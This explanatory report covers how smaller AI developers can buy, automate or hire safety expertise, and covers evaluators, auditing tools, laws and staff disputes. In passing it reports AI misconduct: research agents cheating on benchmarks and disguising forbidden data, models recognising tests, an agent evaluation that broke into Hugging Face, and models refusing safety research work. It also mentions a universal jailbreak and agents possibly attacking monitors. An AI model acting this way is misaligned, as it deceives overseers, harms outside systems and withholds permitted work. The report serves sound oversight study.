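| Longest continuous access | Two to three weeks | Two to three weeks | Not stated |
| Limits on use | Higher than for customers, but capped | Higher than for customers, but capped | Higher than for customers, but capped |
| Control of publication | OpenAI approves anything about the pre-release tests | Google DeepMind writes the summary | Not stated |

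Anthropic named only one outside tester, UK AISI, which tested Claude Opus 4.7's hacking ability and looked for signs of misalignment. Z.ai said it had commissioned no outside tests. The institute found no public mention of any commissioned by DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral.

These testers had more access than ordinary customers but much less than in-house researchers. Switching off Gemini's filters does not remove the refusals the model learned in training, so Google's testers may have missed abilities that a helpful-only version would have revealed. None of the companies reported letting testers examine a model's weights or activations, although the survey listed that option. Two or three weeks is long enough to run existing tests, but developing new ones can take months, as it did for OpenAI's own researchers with their monitorability tests.

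Companies also control much of what the public learns. METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI agents can do on their own, has published findings from pre-release tests of OpenAI models and said OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI has the final say over what appears in its system cards. Both OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay evaluators and say the payment never depends on the result. A contractor might still hesitate to upset a regular client, which is a good reason to also involve government institutes such as CAISI and UK AISI, which have no financial ties to OpenAI.

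Outside evaluators also can't make a company act on their findings. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but UK AISI couldn't verify that the final safeguards worked. The outside tests also finished too late to affect OpenAI's wide deployment of the model inside the company. OpenAI has since agreed to at least some form of embedded evaluators, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197* (2026). If these evaluators work inside the company for long periods, they could examine models before employees start relying on them.

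None of the nine companies in the index reports hiring outsiders to check the quality of its dangerous-capability tests. From 2028, an Illinois law will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The auditor will check whether the company has met its legal obligations under its safety framework, so a company with weak tests could still pass if its framework requires little.

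### What Meta bought

Meta hired outside firms for a wide range of safety work on Muse Spark. Scale AI tested whether the model resisted harmful requests, and Handshake AI tried to jailbreak it. Apollo Research looked for deception and for signs that the model recognised when it was being tested, while Irregular tested the model's hacking ability. In biology, Deloitte, Faculty AI, SecureBio and Frontier Design helped decide which threats to consider, design experiments and interpret the results.

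The biology contracts show that a company can buy advice on what to test as well as the tests. But Meta also had its own team for preparedness, red-teaming and alignment, which could tell contractors what it needed and question their findings. A company with two or three safety staff could sign the same eight contracts but would have trouble briefing the contractors and comparing what they found.

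Even with its purchases, Meta got a D+ for risk assessment from the institute's reviewers, who gave each of the large laboratories a C+. The grade also covers Meta's internal tests, so it isn't evidence that the contractors did poor work. Outsiders can't judge how thorough the contractors were without knowing how long they had or what they were free to publish.

### Could evaluators serve many more developers?

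A few specialist organisations already do much of this work. Apollo Research tested models for all three companies in the table, and Irregular and SecureBio each worked for two. METR chose not to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly because it lacked the capacity and prioritised a longer project with OpenAI.

A team that spends three weeks on each model can test about 17 a year. If the eight second-tier developers each released two models a year, testing those 16 models would take almost all of that team's time. Evaluators could hire more teams, but they would probably have to compete with AI companies for the same people.

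They also have to keep replacing tests that have become too easy. UK AISI spent five months building a simulated company network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra then succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

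Extending public benchmarks to more companies is much cheaper, because evaluators can run the same tests on any released model. The start-up Gray Swan launched a tracker with 17 benchmarks in December 2026, and its results include models from Z.ai, Moonshot and Nvidia, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself and controls the findings, but it has worked for some of the companies it ranks, including on jailbreak tests of GPT-5.5 for OpenAI.

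CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, measures how often models take dishonest shortcuts. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives DeepSeek's model a 75% probability of cheating, compared with 11% for Claude Opus 5.5. A developer with no safety researchers can learn from such a result that its model has a problem, without paying for a test. But it needs people who know its training system to find out which part of the training encouraged the cheating, and the result comes after customers already have the model.

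### How automated audits work

Inspect, an open-source framework from UK AISI, saves developers from building their own testing software. An engineer supplies a set of tasks, a procedure for running the model on them, and a scoring method. Inspect runs the tests, can keep an agent's commands inside an isolated environment, and saves a record for people to read. Ready-made tests are also available, but the developer has to choose the ones that suit its model.

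Petri, which Anthropic released in 2025, automates more of the work by having one AI model investigate another. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes the procedure, in which the model under test is the "target":

1. A person writes a seed instruction that sets out what to investigate. It might ask for a situation in which an accounting agent discovers fraud and its manager wants to keep it quiet.
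2. An auditor model invents the details. It plays the user and makes up the results when the target tries to read a file or send an email.
3. The auditor talks to the target over many turns. It can normally go back to an earlier point and try another approach.
4. A judge model scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception, and the software picks out the most worrying cases for people to read.

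*AuditBench* (2026), a study of auditing methods, ran 106 standard scenarios three times each, which produced about 318 transcripts per model. It selected the 50 that the judge scored as most concerning or bizarre. At ten minutes each, a person could read those 50 in a little over eight hours, so even a very small safety team could manage an audit of this size.

Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, as Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*. UK AISI used an early version to test Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026 Anthropic transferred Petri to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit, which may make competitors more comfortable using it. Petri is free, but there is little evidence that second-tier developers run it before their own releases. Researchers connected with Anthropic have run it, as outsiders, on Z.ai's GLM-4-32B and Alibaba's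 Qwen2.5-72B.

### Can a developer trust a clean audit?

A low score from Petri is weak evidence that a model is safe. Petri's auditor has to invent a whole situation, and *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) warns that the situation can be contrived or inconsistent in ways that let the model tell it is being tested. Contrived tests may also become less reliable over time, since OpenAI reported more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

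Researchers are making the tests more realistic. According to Anthropic, an add-on called Dish runs Petri with the target's real standing instructions and usual surrounding software. Continuation audits start from a real coding session and let the auditor take over as the user. A developer with its own product can supply better material for both methods than an outsider, if someone there has time to prepare it.

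Audit results also depend heavily on the auditor. *ANCHOR* (2026) compared Petri with a specially trained auditor that got agents to carry out harmful tasks in a live environment. On Claude Haiku 4.5, Petri's harm score was 13.0 and ANCHOR's was 82.1. Giving Petri the same tasks and a stronger auditor model made almost no difference. ANCHOR's developers had an interest in showing that their tool found more, and they built it to get past refusals. But a company that had used only Petri could have badly underestimated what a determined user could make the model do.

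### AI agents as safety researchers

AI agents can also look for ways to make a model safer. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten problems, including deception, flattery, jailbreaks and leaking private information. Most of the experiments used small open models from Alibaba, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the Allen Institute for AI.

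Four agents first surveyed the published research on a problem. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their results on a forum. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, wrote a short paper describing it and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the score was the share of possible improvement that the method achieved:

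closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A method that raises a model's score from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to a perfect score. The researchers combined the benchmarks using a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closes 60%, 60% and 10% of the gaps on three benchmarks gets 33%, compared with 43% under an ordinary average. They rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

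The best methods improved the models on all ten problems, including on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and the improved models did better than the originals in almost all the Petri audits. When the agents tried to improve scores on just one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests, so a company needs several good benchmarks for each problem.

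For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience submitted 30 ideas for seven of the problems. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Starting the agents with a human idea did not improve their results.

The comparison was unequal, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck raised it somewhat. But developers care about what it costs to get a working method, and the agents have a clear advantage there. Each agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees, so running five for 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the processors used for training. The human researchers were paid $150 an hour, or $1,200 for a full eight hours on one untested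 idea.

A second-tier developer could use this system, since the code is public. The agents also did not need a stronger model to copy from; about three-quarters of the methods trained a model on its own outputs. Open-weight models are not far behind closed ones, so a developer without access to Claude could probably now run the agents on an open model.

The developer would still have to watch for cheating, which a monitor found in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Some tried to disguise forbidden training data from the reviewer. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating, but they had isolated the test data and built several automated checks to prevent that. A company that skipped these safeguards to save time could end up with a model that had only learned to do well on the tests.

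An early experiment suggests agents might also help with much larger models. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an unfinished version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The winning solution used only about 2,400 examples. However, the unfinished model had already received some alignment training, and the audit did not cover problems outside those ten.

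### Can AI models judge which research is worth doing?

The agents had clear targets because people had already chosen the problems and benchmarks. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could judge which of two safety research proposals is better, a less well-defined task.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only judgements that the researchers felt strongly confident about, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs that should have been relatively easy to judge. Other researchers agreed with the preferred choice an estimated 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

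Random guessing would score 50%, and each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so even Fable 5 may have done only slightly better than chance. It scored higher, 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different research questions. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which rank among the best models on general tests of AI agents, scored close to 50%. The sample is too small to rank the models reliably, but none of them matched the researchers.

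*IdeaTaste* (2026), a larger study outside safety, supports the same conclusion. It compared more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals with papers that people later published. The models often picked the same topics and methods as the human researchers but rarely arrived at the same concrete plans. Expert reviewers, who didn't know which proposals came from AI, rated the models' proposals furthest behind the human papers on chances of success.

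Agents also struggle to carry out a whole project without a clear score. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), researchers gave agents six days to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' original authors rejected both results. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day. When automated reviews pointed out weaknesses, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing course. Two projects are a small sample, and the reviewers knew they were judging AI-written papers, but an inexperienced team would probably find such failures hard to correct.

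Poor judgement is especially dangerous in safety research because a bad result can look like success. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI-written research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other AI agents notice, even if the agents that wrote it were not trying to deceive anyone. The developer would then be wrongly confident that its next model was safe. A company without safety researchers would be less likely to notice such errors than the laboratories that built the agents.

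The agents may also refuse to do the work. Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four leading models as coding assistants on safety research (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). They found no confirmed sabotage, but two Claude models often refused to take part.

### Which steps still need people?

| Step | What a company can buy or automate | What its own staff still have to do |
|---|---|---|
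| Notice | Public benchmarks reveal problems, and agents can survey the research | Recognise which results matter for the company's products |
| Choose | Consultants can advise on threats | Decide which risks deserve money and time |
| Fit | Agents can search for training methods that suit the company's model | Choose the benchmarks and decide which side effects are unacceptable |
| Check | Evaluators and automated audits can run many tests | Judge whether the tests were realistic and investigate odd results |
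| Act | Software can block an action or restrict a tool under rules set in advance | Change, delay or withdraw a model |

The work of fitting a technique to a model has changed the most, because AI agents can try far more methods than a small team could. The choice of benchmarks therefore matters more. A company that gives its agents a poor definition of deception will get a model that avoids only what the definition covers. Acting on results has changed the least, since an evaluator or agent has only the authority the company gives it.

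### Ten people on the inside

If outsiders can do much of the research, a company might need only a small in-house group to put it into practice. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research proposed a version of this in his January 2025 essay *Ten people on the inside*. He imagined a careless company rushing to build powerful AI, where ten employees are seriously worried about misalignment. Management tolerates them but gives them little support.

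Shlegeris argued that these ten could reduce the risk substantially if they chose their measures carefully. The measures would have to use few resources, and he sometimes imagined the group having 3% of the company's computing power. They also couldn't make other employees' work harder, or the company would drop them. The group could use complicated methods internally but should ask very little of anyone else. Researchers at other companies and nonprofits could help by designing techniques for such a group to adopt.

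He also thought that how best to divide the work depended on which company was ahead. If the careless company led the field, more responsible companies should perhaps concentrate on research it could use, even if they did less to make their own products safer. If several companies were about equal, the ten should concentrate on preventing a disaster at their own company and leave research that helps everyone to people elsewhere.

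Several commenters doubted that the group would have that much influence. One, drawing on experience at Google, said almost every useful measure affects other people's work, and even getting information from another team takes up somebody's time. This commenter expected the group to get closer to 0.3% of the company's computing power than 3%, and thought ten typical safety researchers would achieve much less than ten carefully chosen ones. Others warned that management might keep the group away from sensitive projects or stop hiring people with similar concerns.

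The same commenter acknowledged that the group might be able to monitor the company's internal AI use after the fact. OpenAI's monitor for its coding agents works this way, so it doesn't slow down the employee using the agent. A jailbreak filter that adds 1% to computing costs would also be fairly easy to justify. Delaying a release is harder to justify because it affects the whole company. X's safety teams could not get management to act on their warnings about sexualised images, and a stronger technique from outside would not have solved that problem.

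The plan is therefore most convincing for measures that a small team can run by itself. It is also more realistic now than in 2025, because ten people can use automated audits and research agents to do work that once required a larger team.

### Hiring and industry bodies

Hiring from a large laboratory is the most direct way to get knowledge that papers leave out. Shlegeris wrote in the comments that he usually advises safety staff not to leave a company that has very few of them, though it depends on their skills. He made an exception for Anthropic, where he thought one more person would make much less difference. By the same reasoning, an Anthropic researcher might do more good at a second-tier developer, if the new employer gave them enough freedom. But he said most of the people he knew who had left AI companies over safety had found it very unpleasant to work there. A developer with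 a reputation for ignoring safety staff may have trouble recruiting them at any salary.

Experienced safety researchers do become available. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three, including Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who are listed first on the paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company accused the three of mishandling sensitive information, which they dispute. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI says the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns. Korbak or Balesni would bring a new employer knowledge of how reasoning monitors fail, but would have to learn its systems and could not bring OpenAI's confidential data.

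Industry bodies can spread knowledge without anyone changing jobs. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Those six did not include xAI, Mistral or any Chinese developer. Anyone can read the forum's published advice, such as its brief on keeping reasoning text informative, but non-members miss the private discussions in which companies can describe their mistakes more openly.

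The forum can also organise studies that would be expensive for one company. It coordinated and helped pay for a randomised trial at Panoplia Laboratories. The trial tested whether AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave novices more help with laboratory work in a biological threat scenario than the internet alone. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba or Mistral running a similar trial. These companies could learn from the published results, but they would need biologists to judge whether the findings apply to their own, newer models.

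## Does a larger safety team make a developer safer?

A larger safety team is more likely to find and understand problems with a developer's models. But it makes the developer safer only if management will pay for a fix and someone has the power to order one. Most of the evidence comes from events at a few companies, and the people involved often disagree about what happened.

### Skill, willingness and authority

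Skill here means the ability to find a risk and work out what to do about it. Willingness is a company's readiness to give up money, speed or popularity for safety. Authority is the power of its safety staff to change or stop a project.

| What is missing | What outsiders might see | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | The company tries a safeguard and gets it wrong, or misreads a test | Better tools, training, hiring |
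| Willingness | It skips measures that it could easily carry out | Customers, laws, staff who threaten to leave |
| Authority | Safety staff warn of a problem and managers overrule or ignore them | A veto over releases, protection for people who speak up |

Safety measures that don't require researchers are a good test of a company's willingness to act on safety. Any company can publish a whistleblowing policy, which explains how staff can report dangers and how the company will protect those who do. The Future of Life Institute found that only two of the nine companies it graded, Anthropic and OpenAI, had published one. A shortage of safety researchers can't explain why the other seven hadn't.

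A safety team's lack of authority is harder to detect, because outsiders usually hear about it only after a leak, a resignation or a lawsuit. If no such reports appear, managers may be taking the team's advice, or they may be ignoring it while staff keep quiet for fear of losing their jobs.

Suppose a company fixes a serious risk only if its staff find it, its managers agree to pay for a remedy, and someone with enough authority orders the fix. The effect of a better safety team would then depend heavily on the other two steps.

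| | Staff find the risk | Managers agree to pay | Someone orders the remedy | Risks fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large team with little authority | 90% | 50% | 20% | 9% |
| The same company with perfect research | 100% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| The same company with twice the authority | 90% | 50% | 40% | 18% |
| Small team with strong authority | 20% | 80% | 80% | 13% |
| The same company after hiring more researchers | 40% | 80% | 80% | 26% |

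### The dispute over xAI

In February 2026, after half of xAI's 12 founders had left, two former employees told The Verge that the company neglected safety. One called safety a "dead org" at xAI, and the other said there was "zero safety whatsoever" in its chatbot or image model, as Tangermann reported in *Former xAI Staffers Say They Were Burned Out by the Company’s Carelessness*. The second also said that Elon Musk, who controls the company, saw safety as a kind of censorship. Musk attributed some of the departures to a reorganisation meant to speed up the company's work, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*.

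Musk answered the criticism by saying that safety was everyone's job, according to MEXC's *Everyone’s job is safety* (2026). He compared xAI with Tesla and SpaceX, which he said had no safety team either. Anthropic also describes safety as part of the work of all its key teams, but it has specialist teams as well. Shared responsibility works best for faults that engineers come across in their ordinary work. They are much less likely to discover by chance that a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

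Devin Kim, an engineer who joined xAI in 2024 and rose to a leadership position, alleges in a lawsuit filed in June 2026 that the company fired him in September 2025 for raising safety concerns. He says the firing came just before he was due to give xAI's leaders a presentation on AI safety, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* (2026). Kim also says Musk expected proper safety testing, but that his own supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, flouted Musk's directives and rejected the safety mechanisms Kim wanted. Ba led both research and safety at xAI and announced his departure in February 2026, according to Nolan's *X-odus* (2026). Neither xAI nor SpaceX immediately responded to Reuters. Kim's claims have not been established in court.

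If the former employee is right about Musk, the main problem was his unwillingness to support safety work, and a larger safety team would have changed little. If Kim is right, Musk wanted testing but the executive responsible for safety could block it, so a safety lead who reported directly to Musk might have helped. Both accounts could be partly true. Musk might have wanted tests of whether Grok would help with weapons while objecting to limits on what it could say.

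Outside reports give some support to the claim that xAI did little safety research. Siddiqui and colleagues reported that its safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful one in 2026. The reviewers also found that xAI's safety framework named nobody with the power to decide and had no procedure linking dangerous test results to release decisions.

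However, "zero safety" is too strong a description of the company's more recent work. Deutscher (2026) reports in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* that, according to SpaceX, the model set records on two tests of how well models block malicious biology and hacking requests. That is evidence of work on safeguards, but not of research into hidden misbehaviour. The organisation has also changed since February, becoming SpaceX Super Intelligence in October according to *Теперь не SpaceXAI, а SpaceX Super Intelligence. Разработчиков Grok переименовали* (2026), so descriptions of the old xAI may no longer fit.

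### Meta and DeepSeek

Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the Future of Life Institute's index between the winter 2025 edition and July 2026, partly because xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Meta's grade improved only from D to D+. Reviewers credited it with a more detailed safety framework, more internal and external testing, and rewards for people who report flaws that could lead to catastrophe. Other developers had already adopted most of these measures. A company with some skilled staff can apparently adopt them fairly quickly once its managers decide to.

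The higher rank doesn't show that Meta's products became safer. Meta received only a D- for current harms, and reviewers cited a $375 million jury finding over children's safety and incidents involving sexual companion chatbots. Oversight also seems weak. Meta's framework gives its board no power over decisions to release a model, and reviewers criticised the company for enforcing an agreement that stops a former insider from disparaging it.

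DeepSeek has researchers who can train highly capable models, but the institute counted no safety papers from it. The company may assign its researchers to other work, do safety work that it doesn't publish, or leave the subject to the Chinese government. The institute's reviewers called reliance on government guidance "complete passivity".

A lack of general technical skill is the least likely obstacle to safety testing at DeepSeek, since people who can train its models could also run public safety tests. They may lack experience in interpreting the results. Offering the company a finished tool and free help with it could show whether this is the problem. If DeepSeek then used the tool before each release, a lack of skill had probably been the obstacle. If it declined, a larger safety team there would probably struggle to get time and processors.

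### Large laboratories have weakened their promises

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened earlier commitments to pause if their models approached a dangerous level of ability, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic had promised to pause on its own, but now promises only to consider it, depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor is less cautious, and Google DeepMind has effectively dropped its commitment.

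Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several of the index's reviewers are prominent researchers who are very worried about advanced AI. These reviewers may judge the changes to companies' published policies more harshly than other experts would, but the companies did make those changes.

The large laboratories publish most of the field's safety research, so a lack of skill can't explain the retreat. They may have become less willing to give up revenue, but a careful developer could also decide that pausing alone would only let a careless one take the lead. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. All three offers depend on companies in several countries stopping together, and outsiders can't tell whether they are sincere until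 competitors agree to stop.

Researchers at a well-staffed laboratory can also lack resources and authority. Jan Leike co-led Superalignment, the OpenAI team that was supposed to get a fifth of the company's computing power. When he resigned in 2024, he said the team had been "struggling for compute", according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. The following year OpenAI put all its safety governance under its Safety Advisory Group, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, but the company's leaders can still override the group.

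### OpenAI's July incident and October dismissals

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then let staff from METR and a Redwood Research employee work in its offices for six days to study how the models had behaved, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for them.

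In October OpenAI fired Korbak and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had confirmed that they mishandled sensitive information, and it denied that the firings were linked to safety concerns. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* adds that OpenAI said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator but did not publicly specify what else it involved.

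The researchers give a very different account. Korbak said OpenAI never put its complaint about his contact with METR in writing or gave him details. He believes OpenAI fired him for repeatedly warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking its intellectual property, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Wang said the firings were a warning to remaining staff that they could lose their jobs for raising concerns.

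OpenAI has not published evidence that would show outsiders which account is right. If the researchers are right, the company punished people for safety work it had hired them to do, but if OpenAI is right, the case is mainly about confidentiality and is little evidence of the company's attitude to safety. Either way, OpenAI lost three people with rare experience, and their former colleagues may now be more nervous about talking to evaluators.

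Safety concerns still seem to influence OpenAI's decisions. In the week news of the firings broke, it cancelled the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, citing safety. It also introduced faster monitoring for agent misbehavior and stricter rules for engineers who test agents. OpenAI may have acted partly to avoid another embarrassing incident.

So a large safety team isn't enough to prevent every serious failure, though it may still prevent many. To find out, researchers would need to compare OpenAI with a company that builds equally powerful agents but has few safety staff. A developer of weaker agents would be an unfair comparison, since its agents might be unable to cause an incident on the same scale.

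### Developers that look harder find more problems

The number of problems a developer reports depends on how well it looks for them. Suppose one developer's agents cause 10 serious incidents a year and its staff detect 80% of them. Another developer's agents cause 40, but its staff detect only 5%. The more careful developer would report eight incidents and the other would report two.

OpenAI and Anthropic look worse in some comparisons because their larger safety teams find more problems to disclose. Both companies disclosed that they had accidentally exposed models' reasoning to their reward systems, an error that a smaller team might never have noticed. If regulators punished every disclosure, companies would have a reason to stop looking for such errors.

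Outside tests and publicly visible harms allow fairer comparisons, because they don't depend on a company's own monitoring. The Future of Life Institute's grades for current harms are based partly on benchmark results, known incidents, privacy and military use. The large laboratories got the best grades, from B- to C. Z.ai and Alibaba came next with a C-, ahead of Meta's D-, although Meta has published more safety papers than the two combined. Small teams that work on products may therefore do quite well against common harms. The grades are much less informative about rare or hidden misbehaviour, where specialist researchers might make more difference.

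### The safety-usefulness trade-off

Buck Shlegeris describes a simple way to predict which measures a developer will adopt in Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*. The developer is willing to give up only a limited amount of usefulness, such as speed, computing power or revenue. It spends this "safety budget" on whichever measures reduce risk most for their cost. In symbols, it tries to

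maximise Σ sᵢ, subject to Σ cᵢ ≤ B

Here sᵢ is the risk that measure i removes, cᵢ is the usefulness lost by adopting it, and B is the budget for that loss. The sums cover only the measures the developer adopts. The figures below are made up.

| Measure | Usefulness lost | Risk removed | Risk removed per point of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak filter | 1% | 10% | 10 |
| Agent monitor | 3% | 12% | 4 |
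| Three-month delay | 25% | 20% | 0.8 |

If the developer will accept a loss of up to 5%, it adopts the filter and the monitor and has one point left. Research that cut the loss from the delay to 10% would not change this choice, but cutting the loss from the monitor to 1% would free two points for something else. Accepting a larger total loss would also help, but the developer would have to accept 29% to adopt all three.

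The model fits a developer that cares about the same risks as its safety staff but feels rushed, perhaps because a dangerous competitor is a year behind. It also fits a developer whose management cares less but whose safety staff have some bargaining power. The staff might, for example, threaten to resign, and accept whichever package of measures they think removes the most risk for the agreed cost.

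Pressure on a developer to improve safety works badly when it comes from people with different priorities. If poorly informed employees complain, the easiest way to satisfy them may not reduce the risk much. Outside assessors have to focus on points they can justify to their audience. Lawmakers have to choose measures in advance, favour those that inspectors can verify, and overcome opposition from company lobbyists. In these cases, how easy a measure is to explain and check can matter more than how much it improves safety.

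Cheaper techniques help most when a company already wants to reduce a risk, or when its safety staff can bargain for a small concession. They are unlikely to persuade a company that has already refused measures costing almost nothing, such as publishing a whistleblowing policy. Some measures will remain expensive however much the research improves. A company that withholds a model loses the revenue from it, so it may need pressure from customers, staff or governments to do so.

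Shlegeris has become less enthusiastic about the plan he proposed in *Ten people on the inside*, which relies on a small group to implement safety techniques that demand little of the company. He still thinks such groups could prevent a good deal of harm, but he now puts relatively more weight on pushing companies to make larger sacrifices. One reader of the new essay also suggested that as agents become better at hacking, they may be able to attack the monitors, which could make many of these techniques less effective.

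### What the law adds

Laws can make companies do work that their own safety budgets would not cover. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) compares very similar acts passed by three American states. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that California places its main duties on "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million. The European Union and China take different approaches.

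| Rules | Who they cover | Main demands | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties limited to those above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, transparency and incident reports, whistleblower protection | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Very similar | Very similar, without the whistleblower protection | Takes effect in January 2027 |
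| Illinois's SB 315 | Very similar | Similar to California's, plus a yearly independent audit | Takes effect in stages, in January 2027 and January 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Companies that sign; its safety chapter is for models with "systemic risk", which the EU's AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations | Risk assessment, safeguards and incident reports, with simpler compliance for smaller firms | Voluntary, but helps signatories meet binding duties under the AI Act |
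| Chinese rules | Providers of generative AI services to the public in China, with no computing or revenue threshold | Content controls, plus security assessments and registration for many services | A mixture of binding laws, voluntary standards and drafts |

In Illinois, whistleblower protection and a duty to file a disclosure statement begin in 2027, but large developers have until 2028 to publish frameworks and hire auditors (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The state passed its law although the Trump administration strongly opposed state regulation of AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Under a draft federal bill, the national government would license organisations to carry out similar audits.

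The fines are small for companies of this size. All three states can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, and New York and Illinois can fine up to $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, and far less for Meta or Alibaba. Bad publicity might worry these companies more.

### Researchers or documents?

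Most of these duties require developers to produce documents. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version before final passage, requires a large developer to explain how it decides that a model is dangerous, reviews safeguards before release and manages risks from its own internal use. Lawyers and compliance staff could write much of this. But the developer must also follow its framework and may not make materially false statements about it, so if it promises to run difficult tests, it needs people who can run them. This gives a company that wants to avoid hiring researchers a reason to promise less.

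Illinois goes further with its audits, which Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes as a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification. The auditing firm must have experience employing or contracting technical experts in model safety. This could create more jobs for safety experts at auditing firms than at developers. Auditors must also assess whether the company has given the responsible senior staff enough authority, which no other duty in the three state laws addresses as directly.

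Whistleblower protection helps staff who can recognise a danger but lack the power to stop it. The Illinois version protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer in another job may not qualify. California's protections took effect after xAI fired Kim but before OpenAI fired Korbak, Balesni and Wang. Whether those protections would help the three former OpenAI employees depends on what they reported and to whom.

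The American laws also focus on very large harms. Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Grok's sexualised images of real people would not meet that definition. Chinese rules emphasise harmful content more, which may partly explain why Z.ai's safety staff work mainly on classifiers and jailbreaks. In Europe, regulation has not yet produced a highly rated developer, and Mistral came last in the index.

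### Which developers do the laws miss?

A capable model can fall below the computing thresholds. Developers often estimate the computing needed for basic training as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of training tokens. Many large models use only a small part of their parameters at a time. A model that used 40 billion per token and trained on 30 trillion tokens would need about 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations. That is 72% of the European threshold and only 7% of the American one. If reinforcement learning doubled the total, the model would cross the European threshold but remain far below the American one.

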